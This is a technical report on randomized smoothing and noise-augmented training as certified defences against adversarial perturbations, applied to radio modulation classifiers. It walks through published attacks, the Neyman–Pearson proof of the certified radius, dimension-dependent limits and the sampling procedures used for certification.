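# Randomized smoothing and training on noisy data as a certified defence for neural classifiers of radio and other signals

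## Adversarial perturbations, radio classifiers and the kinds of defence

Randomized smoothing makes a neural classifier's answers provably stable against small changes in the input. An ordinary trained network, the base classifier, labels many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise added, and the most common label becomes the answer. This whole procedure is called the smoothed classifier. The larger the winning label's share of the votes, the larger the certified radius, which is a distance within which no added signal can change the answer. Networks trained only on clean data tend to label the noisy copies inconsistently, so in practice the method is combined with training on noisy data. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) traces the method's popularity to three papers from 2019. The best-known results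 concern images, but the mathematics also applies to radio signals, sound recordings and motion-sensor output, because these are lists of numbers too.

### A small signal, designed to mislead

An adversarial perturbation is a small signal that an attacker computes so that adding it to an input changes the class the network returns. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, wrote the attacker's problem as a minimisation. For an input $x$ that the classifier labels $\hat{l}(x)$, the attacker wants

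$$\min_{r}\ \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{l}(x+r)\neq \hat{l}(x).$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The square of this norm is the energy of a sampled signal, so the norm is the natural measure in wireless work, where attackers have limited power. Nobody solves the problem exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate the solution using the gradient of the network's loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest.

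Random noise does far less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same energy. Consider, for example, a linear classifier that decides between two classes by the sign of $w\cdot x + b$. Only the part of a perturbation that lies along $w$ changes the score, so an attacker who knows $w$ puts the whole perturbation in that direction. A random vector in $d$ dimensions spreads its energy over $d$ perpendicular directions, so the part along $w$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length. Random noise therefore has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the adversarial perturbation to push the input across the boundary.

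Neural networks are not linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the same scaling holds for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries do not bend too sharply, and found that it held closely for image networks. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the result for linear classifiers to Gaussian noise. For 256 input numbers, the scaling gives a factor of 16 in length, or 256 in energy. This is only a rough guide, because the constants in the theorem are loose for a single random direction.

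A classifier can withstand a good deal of random noise even at inputs very close to a decision boundary, so accuracy in noise is poor evidence of security. Nor does an attacker need full control over the perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues also analysed perturbations confined to a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, where the penalty falls to $\sqrt{d/m}$. If the subspace has only one per cent of the input's dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation just ten times as long as the ideal one.

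Radio experiments are consistent with the geometry. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication* (2024) tests neural networks for LoRa, a low-power radio standard for connected devices. Gaussian noise never caused a major drop in the networks' accuracy, but perturbations designed against a network fooled it.

### A window of 128 I/Q samples

A transmitter sends data by varying the amplitude, phase or frequency of a carrier wave according to a modulation scheme. QPSK, for instance, switches among four phases, while 64-QAM uses 64 combinations of amplitude and phase. The receiver compares the incoming wave with a cosine and a sine at the carrier frequency and records two numbers at each time step, the in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q) components. A modulation classifier identifies the scheme from a short run of these I/Q samples. Spectrum monitors use such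 classifiers to identify nearby transmitters.

Engineers used to recognize a signal's modulation with hand-built statistics. In *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) gave a convolutional network windows of 128 raw samples. Each window is a 2 × 128 array, so the classifier's input is a vector of 256 real numbers. At roughly a million samples per second, a window lasts about 128 microseconds and spans between 8 and 16 symbols, the units in which digital schemes send their bits. This report uses such a window as its running example.

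Radio engineers compare strengths as energy ratios in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Three ratios recur:

- the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR);
- the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the attacker's energy over that of the legitimate signal;
- the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), the attacker's energy over that of the noise.

Suppose the legitimate signal in a window has ℓ2 norm 1, and so energy 1, and the attacker adds a perturbation of norm 0.1. The perturbation's energy is 0.01, so the PSR is −20 dB. If the SNR is 10 dB, the noise has energy 0.1, ten times the perturbation's, so the PNR is −10 dB. In decibels, PNR equals PSR plus SNR. For a ratio of lengths, the logarithm is multiplied by 20 instead of 10, so a designed perturbation's sixteenfold advantage over a random one is about 24 dB.

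Most radio papers test on one public dataset, RML2016.10a. In *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, O'Shea and West (2016) built it from synthetic signals using an open-source software-radio toolkit. The analogue modulations carry speech from a podcast episode, and the digital ones carry text from the works of Shakespeare. A simulated channel then adds clock drift, frequency offset, fading and thermal noise. The dataset has 220,000 windows, a thousand for each combination of 11 modulations and 20 SNR levels, which run from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2. O'Shea and West state that they scaled every window to unit energy. This is worth checking on the data as loaded, because every conversion between a radius and a decibel figure depends on it.

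The usual target network is VT-CNN2, a modest network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, the last with an output for each modulation. Its designers tuned it on an earlier dataset, which DeepSig, the distributor, lists as RadioML 2016.04C. The 87.4 per cent accuracy that O'Shea and colleagues reported is also for that dataset, so it is not a baseline for RML2016.10a. A classifier cannot realistically reach 100 per cent on data of this kind, because different modulations can produce the same signal. When the speaker pauses, wideband FM and one form of AM both reduce to a bare carrier tone, and an 8PSK window whose symbols happen to use only four of the eight phases looks exactly like QPSK.

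RML2016.10a also has an error in its AM modulations, which later releases corrected, according to the documentation of *MIGOU-MOD*, a later set of recorded signals. Researchers still use the dataset; *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) used it with VT-CNN2 as the testbed. Some newer work uses RML2018.01A, which has 24 modulations and windows of 1,024 samples. Each input has 2,048 numbers, so by the same $\sqrt{d}$ argument the designed perturbation has an advantage of about 33 dB over random noise.

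### The first attack on a modulation classifier

The subject began with Sadeghi and Larsson's 2018 paper, which attacked VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a. Their first attack assumes an adversary who knows the network and the exact input window. For each class, the algorithm computes the gradient direction towards that class, then uses bisection, repeatedly halving the search interval, to find the shortest step in that direction that changes the label. It then chooses the class that needs the shortest step. At all three SNR levels they plotted, a perturbation about as strong as the noise caused 100 per cent misclassification, and perturbations at least ten times weaker than the noise still cut accuracy considerably.

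They also built a universal perturbation, one fixed signal meant to make the network misclassify any window, because an attacker would find it hard to know the exact window in advance. They collected gradient directions from a sample of inputs (50 in their timing test) and took the first principal component, the single direction that captures the most variation among them. At a PSR of −10 dB this halved the network's accuracy, while Gaussian jamming of the same power reduced it much less. The universal signal worked nearly as well when they computed it on a different substitute network and shifted it randomly in time, so an attacker doesn't need to know the target network or synchronise with the transmitter.

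One remaining assumption in the attacker's favour was that the perturbation reached the classifier's input exactly as designed. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, later showed that an attack that ignores the channel loses most of its effect at low power.

### Tested defences and proved ones

The most common defence is adversarial training. The engineer attacks the network during training, adds the attacked windows to the clean ones with their correct labels, and minimises a weighted sum of the losses on the two sets, often with equal weights. This makes the network more robust to attack. In Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, a large transformer trained this way kept 86.3 per cent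 accuracy at a PNR of −30 dB and 63.1 per cent at −10 dB. Those figures are for projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several gradient steps and pulls the result back inside the permitted size after each one. Accuracy could differ under another attack of the same size.

That makes adversarial training an empirical defence, meaning that the evidence for it is its record against particular attacks. Denoising is another empirical defence. In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to map a disturbed signal back towards the clean ones before classification. They report that, under PGD attacks, robust accuracy was at least 20.58 per cent higher, in relative terms, than with PGD-based adversarial training. Against stronger attacks of types that the adversarial training had not included, the relative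 gain was at least 39.72 per cent. The larger second gain reflects how poorly adversarial training generalises to attacks it was not trained on. The evidence for the denoiser is also limited to tests against particular attacks, in this case seven methods at chosen strengths.

Anderson and colleagues describe an "arms race" in which each new defence seemed to meet a stronger attack, often an adaptive one designed against that particular defence. Researchers developed certified defences in response. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the classifier's answer at a given input stays the same for every perturbation up to a stated size, however the perturbation was computed. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, state this requirement formally for modulation classifiers: for every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon$, the answers at $x$ and at $x+\delta$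 agree with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The allowance $\alpha$ is needed because randomized smoothing estimates its vote from a finite number of noisy copies of the input.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If an attack of length 0.1 succeeds, that distance is at most 0.1. A certificate of 0.02 for the same classifier and input shows that the distance is at least 0.02. A failed attack establishes neither bound, since a better attack may exist. A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same for perturbations up to the certified size, and that answer may be wrong. The more useful figure is therefore certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r.

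Other certification methods either search the network's behaviour exhaustively or compute outer bounds on its possible outputs for a permitted set of inputs. Exact certification is NP-hard for common networks, meaning that no efficient general algorithm for it is known, and the outer bounds tend to get looser as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids these problems because it uses only the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input. It therefore applies to any classifier without modification, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) relies on this property. However, it requires running the network many times for each input.

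### Three procedures that share the name "smoothing"

Papers on radio use "smoothing" for procedures that support very different claims. Noise augmentation supports the weakest claims. It adds random noise to the training examples, then runs the trained network once per input as usual. Kim and colleagues called this randomized smoothing, and their network withstood their attacks better when trained with small amounts of noise. As with adversarial training, this result is empirical, and noise augmentation alone gives no proof of robustness.

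A second procedure adds noise at test time as well as in training, and takes a vote among the noisy copies. Kim and colleagues drew 20 noisy copies of each attacked window and ran a statistical test on the counts of the two leading classes. One 64-QAM window, which the attacker had disguised as 16-QAM, received 14 votes for the true class and 6 for the false one. If the two classes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11.5 per cent of the time, so at 95 per cent confidence the classifier abstained. In another case all 20 votes went to the correct class, and the paper calls the result certified. The test establishes that the leading class is the more frequent of the two at this received window, but it gives no distance over which that remains true, and Kim and colleagues did not compute one.

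Only a vote together with a computed radius gives a certificate. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* has that step: Zhang and colleagues estimate how often the base classifier returns its top class and its runner-up under noise, and convert those two probabilities and the noise level σ into a radius in the ℓ2 norm. How the network was trained has no bearing on whether the proof holds. It has a great deal to do with whether the radius is large enough to be worth having. "Randomized smoothing" is best kept for this full procedure. (Label smoothing, which appears beside Gaussian noise injection in Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues' *Countermeasures against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, is unrelated: it softens the target labels during training.)

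A reader who meets the word "certified" in a radio paper should look for a radius and for what that radius means at the receiver. To apply the defence, an engineer first specifies what the attacker can add to the signal, at what point in the receiving chain, and with how much energy. The engineer then trains the network with a suitable level of noise, certifies it on held-out windows, and converts the radii into PSR to compare them with the power an attacker could plausibly deliver. Finally, the engineer checks what lies outside the proof. The guarantee covers additive perturbations of bounded length, and may not hold against an attacker who can delay, rescale or replace the signal. *Position* (2025) warns in its full title that certified robustness "does not (yet) imply model security".

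## Why adding Gaussian noise gives a guaranteed radius

A small shift in the input can reverse a network's answer, but it can only slightly change the vote among noisy copies of that input. The noise distributions around two nearby inputs overlap, so the base classifier labels largely the same points in both cases. The certified radius is calculated from the largest change in the vote that a shift of a given size could cause.

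### The theorem

Let $f$ be the base classifier, which takes a vector of $d$ real numbers (256 for the radio window) and returns a class. The smoothed classifier $g$ is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The notation on the right means that every coordinate receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $p_A$ for the probability of the most frequent class, $c_A$, and $p_B$ for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g(x+\delta)=c_A$ for every perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2<R$, where

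$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $a$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses the calculation. It takes a probability and returns the number of standard deviations from the mean at which that share of the bell curve lies below. So $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx2.33$. Because the bell curve is symmetric, $\Phi^{-1}(1-p)=-\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With only two classes $p_B=1-p_A$, and the formula reduces to

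$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, a base classifier that returns the top class on 90 per cent of noisy copies gives $R=0.5\times1.28=0.64$, and one that does so on 99 per cent gives $R=0.5\times2.33=1.16$. This noise level is common for images but too high for the unit-energy radio window, where the noise would have energy $256\times0.25=64$ against the signal's 1. With $\sigma=0.05$, the same percentages give radii of 0.064 and 0.116. Doubling $\sigma$ doubles the radius only if the top class keeps the same share of the votes, and more noise usually lowers that share.

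The theorem holds for any $f$, including a random function. It also holds with a lower bound in place of $p_A$ and an upper bound in place of $p_B$, which matters because engineers can only estimate these probabilities from samples.

With more than two classes, the general formula can give a much larger radius than the two-class one. Suppose $p_A=0.6$ and the remaining votes are scattered, so that $p_B=0.1$. At $\sigma=0.5$ the general formula gives 0.38, while the two-class formula, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, gives 0.13. The general formula can also certify a class with less than half the votes. Cohen and colleagues still used the two-class formula in their experiments, because they found that most of the remaining votes usually went to a single runner-up.

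### The proof for two classes

For a fixed perturbation $\delta$, let $X=x+\varepsilon$ be a noisy copy of the original input and $Y=x+\delta+\varepsilon$ a noisy copy of the perturbed one. The base classifier returns $c_A$ on some region $S$ of the input space. We know only that $X$ lands in $S$ with probability $p_A$. The smoothed classifier still returns $c_A$ for the perturbed input if $Y$ lands in $S$ with probability above one half. The proof therefore has to find the region least likely to contain $Y$ among all regions that contain $X$ with probability $p_A$.

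Each point $z$ in the set adds its density $\mu_X(z)$ to the set's probability under $X$ and its density $\mu_Y(z)$ to the set's probability under $Y$. To reach $p_A$ under $X$ with the least probability under $Y$, we take the points with the lowest ratio $\mu_Y(z)/\mu_X(z)$ first and stop when the probability under $X$ reaches $p_A$. This rule is known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Neyman and Pearson published in 1933 to find the most powerful test for telling two distributions apart.

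To see why the rule is right, let $S^*$ be the region it selects, containing the points whose ratio is at most some threshold $t$. Any other region with the same probability under $X$ replaces part of $S^*$ with outside points of equal total probability under $X$. Since the added points have higher ratios than the ones they replace, the exchange cannot lower the probability under $Y$.

For two Gaussians with the same $\sigma$ and centres $x$ and $x+\delta$, the ratio is

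$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^{T}z}{\sigma^2}+b\right),$$

where $b$ does not depend on $z$. The ratio rises as $z$ moves in the direction of $\delta$ and stays constant in every perpendicular direction. The points with the lowest ratios therefore form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$:

$$S^*=\left\{z:\ \delta^{T}(z-x)\le\sigma\|\delta\|_2\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\right\}.$$

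The worst base classifier is thus a linear one, and only positions along $\delta$ matter. Measured from $x$ in that direction, $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero, $Y$ is Gaussian with mean $\|\delta\|_2$, and the boundary is at $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The probability that $Y$ stays on the $c_A$ side is

$$\mathbb{P}(Y\in S^*)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This exceeds one half exactly when the expression in the brackets is positive, which means $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. That completes the proof.

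By the same expression, the correct class's guaranteed share of the vote falls as the perturbation grows. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, the correct class keeps at least 75 per cent of the votes under a perturbation of length 0.3 and at least 61 per cent under one of length 0.5. The guarantee falls to one half at length 0.64. If $p_A$ is 0.99 instead, the correct class keeps at least 85 per cent at that length.

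The formula for the radius does not contain the dimension $d$, although the noise gets longer as $d$ grows. In 256 dimensions with $\sigma=0.5$, a typical noise vector has length $\sigma\sqrt{d}=8$, more than twelve times the radius of 0.64. This gap reflects the same $\sqrt{d}$ advantage that designed perturbations have over random ones, because only the noise's component along $\delta$, here about 0.5, helps to mask $\delta$.

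### Tight for the worst classifier, loose for some others

No formula can certify a larger radius from the same information. For any $\delta$ longer than $R$, the half-space classifier from the proof gives exactly the observed probabilities at $x$, but its smoothed version changes its answer at $x+\delta$. Someone who knows only $p_A$ and $p_B$ cannot rule out that the network is this classifier, so cannot certify $\delta$. Cohen and colleagues concluded that, given only the class probabilities, the perturbations that Gaussian smoothing provably withstands form exactly an ℓ2 ball.

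For a two-class linear classifier, $f(x)=\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot x+b)$, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary, $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_2$, for every $\sigma$. Smoothing leaves such a classifier unchanged, because symmetric noise centred on a point falls mostly on that point's side of the boundary. If the boundary is 0.3 away, noise of $\sigma=0.5$ gives $p_A=0.73$ and noise of $\sigma=1$ gives $p_A=0.62$, but both lead to $R=0.3$.

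For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one, so a small certified radius is not evidence that an attack exists just beyond it. Cohen and colleagues gave an example in which the input is a single number, $\sigma=1$, and the base classifier returns class −1 between −0.613 and 0.613 and class 1 everywhere else. At $x=0$, class 1 gets 54 per cent of the votes, which certifies a radius of only 0.1. But moving $x$ away from zero in either direction makes the noisy inputs less likely to land in that interval, so class 1 gains votes and no perturbation of any size can change the answer.

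### The same result as a limit on slope

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* treats the vote as a count of labels. An equivalent statement concerns how steeply the smoothed score can change. Let $h$ be any function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, and let $\hat h(x)$ be its average over Gaussian noise around $x$. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives a proof that

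$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x+\delta))-\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))\right|\le\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

$\Phi^{-1}(\hat h)$ is Lipschitz with constant $1/\sigma$, so between any two points it changes by at most $1/\sigma$ times the distance between them. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) contains an independent proof based on the Neyman–Pearson argument.

To derive the formula for several classes, let $h$ equal 1 where the base classifier returns $c_A$ and 0 elsewhere, so that $\hat h(x)=p_A$. When the input moves by $\delta$, the transformed score of $c_A$ falls from $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$. The transformed score of any other class starts at $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ or lower and rises by at most the same amount. It can therefore reach the score of $c_A$ only if $2\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\ge\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$. The smallest $\|\delta\|_2$ that satisfies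 this inequality is $R$, and the theorem divides by two because both scores can move.

The average $\hat h$ is also Lipschitz without the $\Phi^{-1}$ transform, and *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* includes a simple proof with constant $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ for $\sigma=1$. But a radius based on that constant can never exceed about $0.63\sigma$, even when every vote goes to the same class. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ first removes this limit because the resulting bound reflects how slowly the average can change when it is already close to 0 or 1.

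### Earlier, looser bounds

The method is slightly older than the tight theorem. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced it as a provable defence under the name PixelDP and used it to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs. Their proof borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how to add noise to a calculation so that the output reveals little about any one part of the input. Gaussian noise of sufficient strength guarantees that

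$$\mathbb{P}(f(X)=c)\le e^{\beta}\,\mathbb{P}(f(Y)=c)+\gamma$$

for every class $c$, where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are small numbers that depend on $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$. If the top class leads by enough at $x$, this inequality keeps it in front at $x+\delta$. The noise satisfies the inequality with room to spare, however, so the resulting radius is smaller than necessary.

Bai Li and colleagues then obtained a larger radius from the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For noise centred on $x$ and on $x+\delta$, the divergence of order $\alpha$ is $\alpha\|\delta\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and running a classifier on the noisy inputs cannot increase it. They calculated how large the divergence must be before the top class can change. Their bound is still loose because it reduces the difference between the two distributions to a single number, whereas the Neyman–Pearson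 proof uses the full distributions.

Putting the worked example, with $\sigma=0.5$ and two classes, into the three formulas gives these radii:

| Proof | $p_A=0.9$ | $p_A=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues, differential privacy | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Bai Li and colleagues, Rényi divergence | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Cohen and colleagues, Neyman–Pearson | 0.64 | 1.16 |

The classifier is the same in every row and so is its actual robustness. Only the amount that the proof can establish differs.

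### A vote with discarded copies breaks the guarantee

The proof compares the probability of one fixed region under two positions of the noise. It does not cover a system that discards some noisy copies, such as those on which the network is not confident, and counts votes only among the rest, because the share of copies kept also changes as the input moves. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, showed that putting such a vote into the ordinary formula can certify a ball in which the label changes.

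Their simplest counterexample has one input number, $\sigma=1$ and a confidence filter that keeps only noisy copies below −1 (labelled 0) or above 1 (labelled 1). At $x=-0.1$, label 0 gets 57.6 per cent of the retained votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the predicted label changes at zero, only 0.1 away. They also found verified label changes inside the supposed radii of a confidence filter that other researchers had released.

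The remedy is to count discarded copies in the total. Suppose a system keeps one noisy copy in ten, and nine-tenths of the kept copies receive label A and the rest label B. The correct inputs to the formula are 0.09 and 0.01, which give a radius of $0.49\sigma$, whereas 0.9 and 0.1 would give $1.28\sigma$. The ordinary calculation remains valid if the kept inputs form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. An engineer may also pass every noisy copy through a fixed signal filter, since the filter becomes part of the base classifier.

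### Why certificates for other norms shrink with dimension

The ℓ2 ball models an attacker whose perturbation has limited energy. Image researchers often use the ℓ∞ norm instead, which measures the largest change to any single coordinate. For a radio signal, an ℓ∞ bound would cap the perturbation's amplitude at each sample.

An ℓ2 certificate implies an ℓ∞ one. If none of an input's $d$ coordinates changes by more than $r$, the perturbation has ℓ2 length at most $r\sqrt{d}$, so an ℓ2 radius of $R$ guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of $R/\sqrt{d}$. For an input of 256 numbers, $R=0.64$ becomes 0.04. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers, it becomes 0.0016. That is less than half a brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255, while attacks in the image literature commonly change every pixel by 8 levels.

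Three papers from 2020 show that other kinds of noise generally do no better than Gaussian noise.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, with a symmetric, continuous distribution and variance $\sigma^2$. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the coordinates and compares the total with a threshold. Shifting every coordinate by $r$ moves the total by $dr$, but the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The shift therefore overtakes the noise when $r$ is around $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. For two classes and the ℓ∞ norm, their bound on the largest certifiable radius is

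$$r_\infty\le\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2d}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}.$$

At $p_A=0.9$ this equals $2.24\,\sigma/\sqrt{d}$, while Gaussian noise achieves $1.28\,\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. Noise of this type could therefore improve on the Gaussian by a factor of at most 1.75. A different noise might still help if networks classified more accurately under it, but Kumar and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on the vote at a given $\sigma$.

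Some alternatives to Gaussian noise give much weaker guarantees. Noise drawn uniformly from a cube can certify an ℓ2 radius of at most $2\sqrt{3}\,\sigma/\sqrt{d}$, even if the vote is unanimous. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $d=256$ dimensions, that limit is 0.11, while Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 0.64 at $p_A=0.9$.

If a noise distribution protects every possible base classifier, shifting it by a permitted perturbation must produce a distribution that is hard to distinguish from the original. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved, without assuming independence, that for a fixed ℓ∞ radius this requires the variance in at least 99 per cent of coordinates to grow in proportion to $d$. They argued that, because pixel values have a fixed range, the noise must eventually overwhelm the image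 as $d$ grows. They also concluded that dividing the Gaussian ℓ2 radius by $\sqrt{d}$ gives close to the best ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general result. It lets the noise distribution vary arbitrarily from one input to the next and requires only that, for any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier can still distinguish their noisy copies. Without this weak accuracy condition, enormous noise would make the smoothed classifier constant, and so perfectly robust but useless. Under the condition, no scheme that uses only the class probabilities can certify an ℓ∞ radius that shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For the ℓ2 norm, the limit is a constant. Gaussian noise reaches both limits, up to constant factors.

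The choice of noise still matters for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Yang and colleagues showed that the best noise distribution has cubic contours for ℓ1 and spherical contours for ℓ2. On ImageNet, uniform noise certified 42 per cent of test images at an ℓ1 radius of 2, compared with 26 per cent for the previous best method. For ℓ2 they tried several other spherical distributions, and none beat the Gaussian.

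Even under these theorems, high-dimensional inputs are not always harder to protect. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that a high-resolution image can tolerate more noise than a low-resolution one. If a classifier first averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels, the averaging halves the standard deviation of the noise, so the classifier can use twice the $\sigma$ and certify twice the ℓ2 radius. The image has four times as many coordinates, which doubles $\sqrt{d}$, so the implied ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The noise variance has grown in proportion to $d$, as the theorem of Blum and colleagues requires, but the image remains recognisable because its extra pixels are redundant. The ℓ∞ radius shrinks when the added coordinates are not redundant enough to allow this increase in noise.

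The ℓ2 radius falls with dimension $d$ only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as coordinates are added. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound on the radius by Wu and colleagues for continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. The bound is $5/\sqrt{d}$ times the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise, approximately $p_A$. For Gaussian noise with a fixed $\sigma$, the radius of that ball grows like $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the factors of $\sqrt{d}$ cancel and leave a limit of roughly $5\sigma$ for ordinary values of $p_A$.

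### Certifying more by measuring more

All these limits apply to certificates that rely on class probabilities under a single noise distribution. Yang and colleagues noted that certificates could avoid them by using extra information about the base classifier. One existing algorithm used many more statistics of the classifier's output, but ran 100 times slower.

The certified radius is also larger if the base classifier's score is Lipschitz with a known constant, which limits its slope. The worst case in the proof is a classifier whose score jumps from 1 to 0 at a flat boundary, and a Lipschitz score cannot jump. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) shows that the smoothed score then changes more slowly, which increases the radius. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) derives a related bound that applies near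 a particular input. This approach requires proving a slope limit for the network first, whereas standard randomized smoothing works with any classifier without analysing it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, kept that freedom but also measured how often the base classifier returns the correct class under a second noise distribution, which can be the original noise restricted to a ball around the input. For example, $p_A$ might be 0.6, with the classifier right on every noisy copy inside a ball that holds half the noise. The worst case in the ordinary proof is a classifier that is right only in a half-space, whose boundary would be $0.25\sigma$ from the input. In 256 dimensions the ball has a radius of about $16\sigma$, so the half-space classifier would get roughly 40 per cent of the copies inside it wrong. The second measurement rules that classifier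 out, and the worst classifier consistent with both measurements allows a larger certified radius.

To find the new radius, Li and colleagues minimise the vote at $x+\delta$ over all classifiers that match both measurements. The Neyman–Pearson lemma does not cover the extra constraint, so they solve an equivalent problem with two unknown multipliers by binary search and one-dimensional numerical integration. They then search for the largest $\|\delta\|_2$ at which the minimum stays above one half.

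"Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing" proves that the certified ℓ2 radius is at least $0.02\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for sufficiently large $d$, if the classifier makes essentially no errors inside a ball that contains a fixed share of the noise samples. The proof requires a modified Gaussian whose noise vectors vary more in length, because ordinary Gaussian vectors in high dimensions nearly all have a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. An ℓ2 radius that grows like $\sqrt{d}$ gives an ℓ∞ radius that no longer shrinks as $d$ increases.

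The small constant makes this guarantee more useful for large images than for short signals. The guaranteed radius is $7.8\sigma$ at ImageNet size. For a radio window of 256 numbers, even if 256 is large enough for the guarantee to apply, it is $0.32\sigma$, well below the $1.28\sigma$ that the ordinary formula gives at $p_A=0.9$. The actual radius from double sampling can be larger than this minimum. Sampling error also removes much of the growth with dimension, because sampling a finite number of noisy copies cannot rule out classifier errors inside the ball. With 100,000 copies, Li and colleagues still certified larger radii than the ordinary method on three image datasets, and more copies widened the gap.

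## How to compute a certificate, and what it costs in samples and time

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so in practice a certificate is based on a count of votes. Cohen and colleagues gave two procedures that use this count. PREDICT returns only a class, and about a hundred votes are often enough. CERTIFY also returns a radius, and usually takes thousands of votes or more.

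### PREDICT returns a class or abstains

PREDICT takes the input $x$, the noise level $\sigma$, the number of votes $n$ and a permitted failure probability $\alpha$. It has four steps:

1. Add $n$ fresh draws of noise to $x$ and run the base classifier on each noisy copy.
2. Find the two classes with the most votes, and call their counts $n_A$ and $n_B$.
3. Calculate the probability that $n_A+n_B$ tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly.
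4. Return the leading class if that probability is at most $\alpha$, and abstain otherwise.

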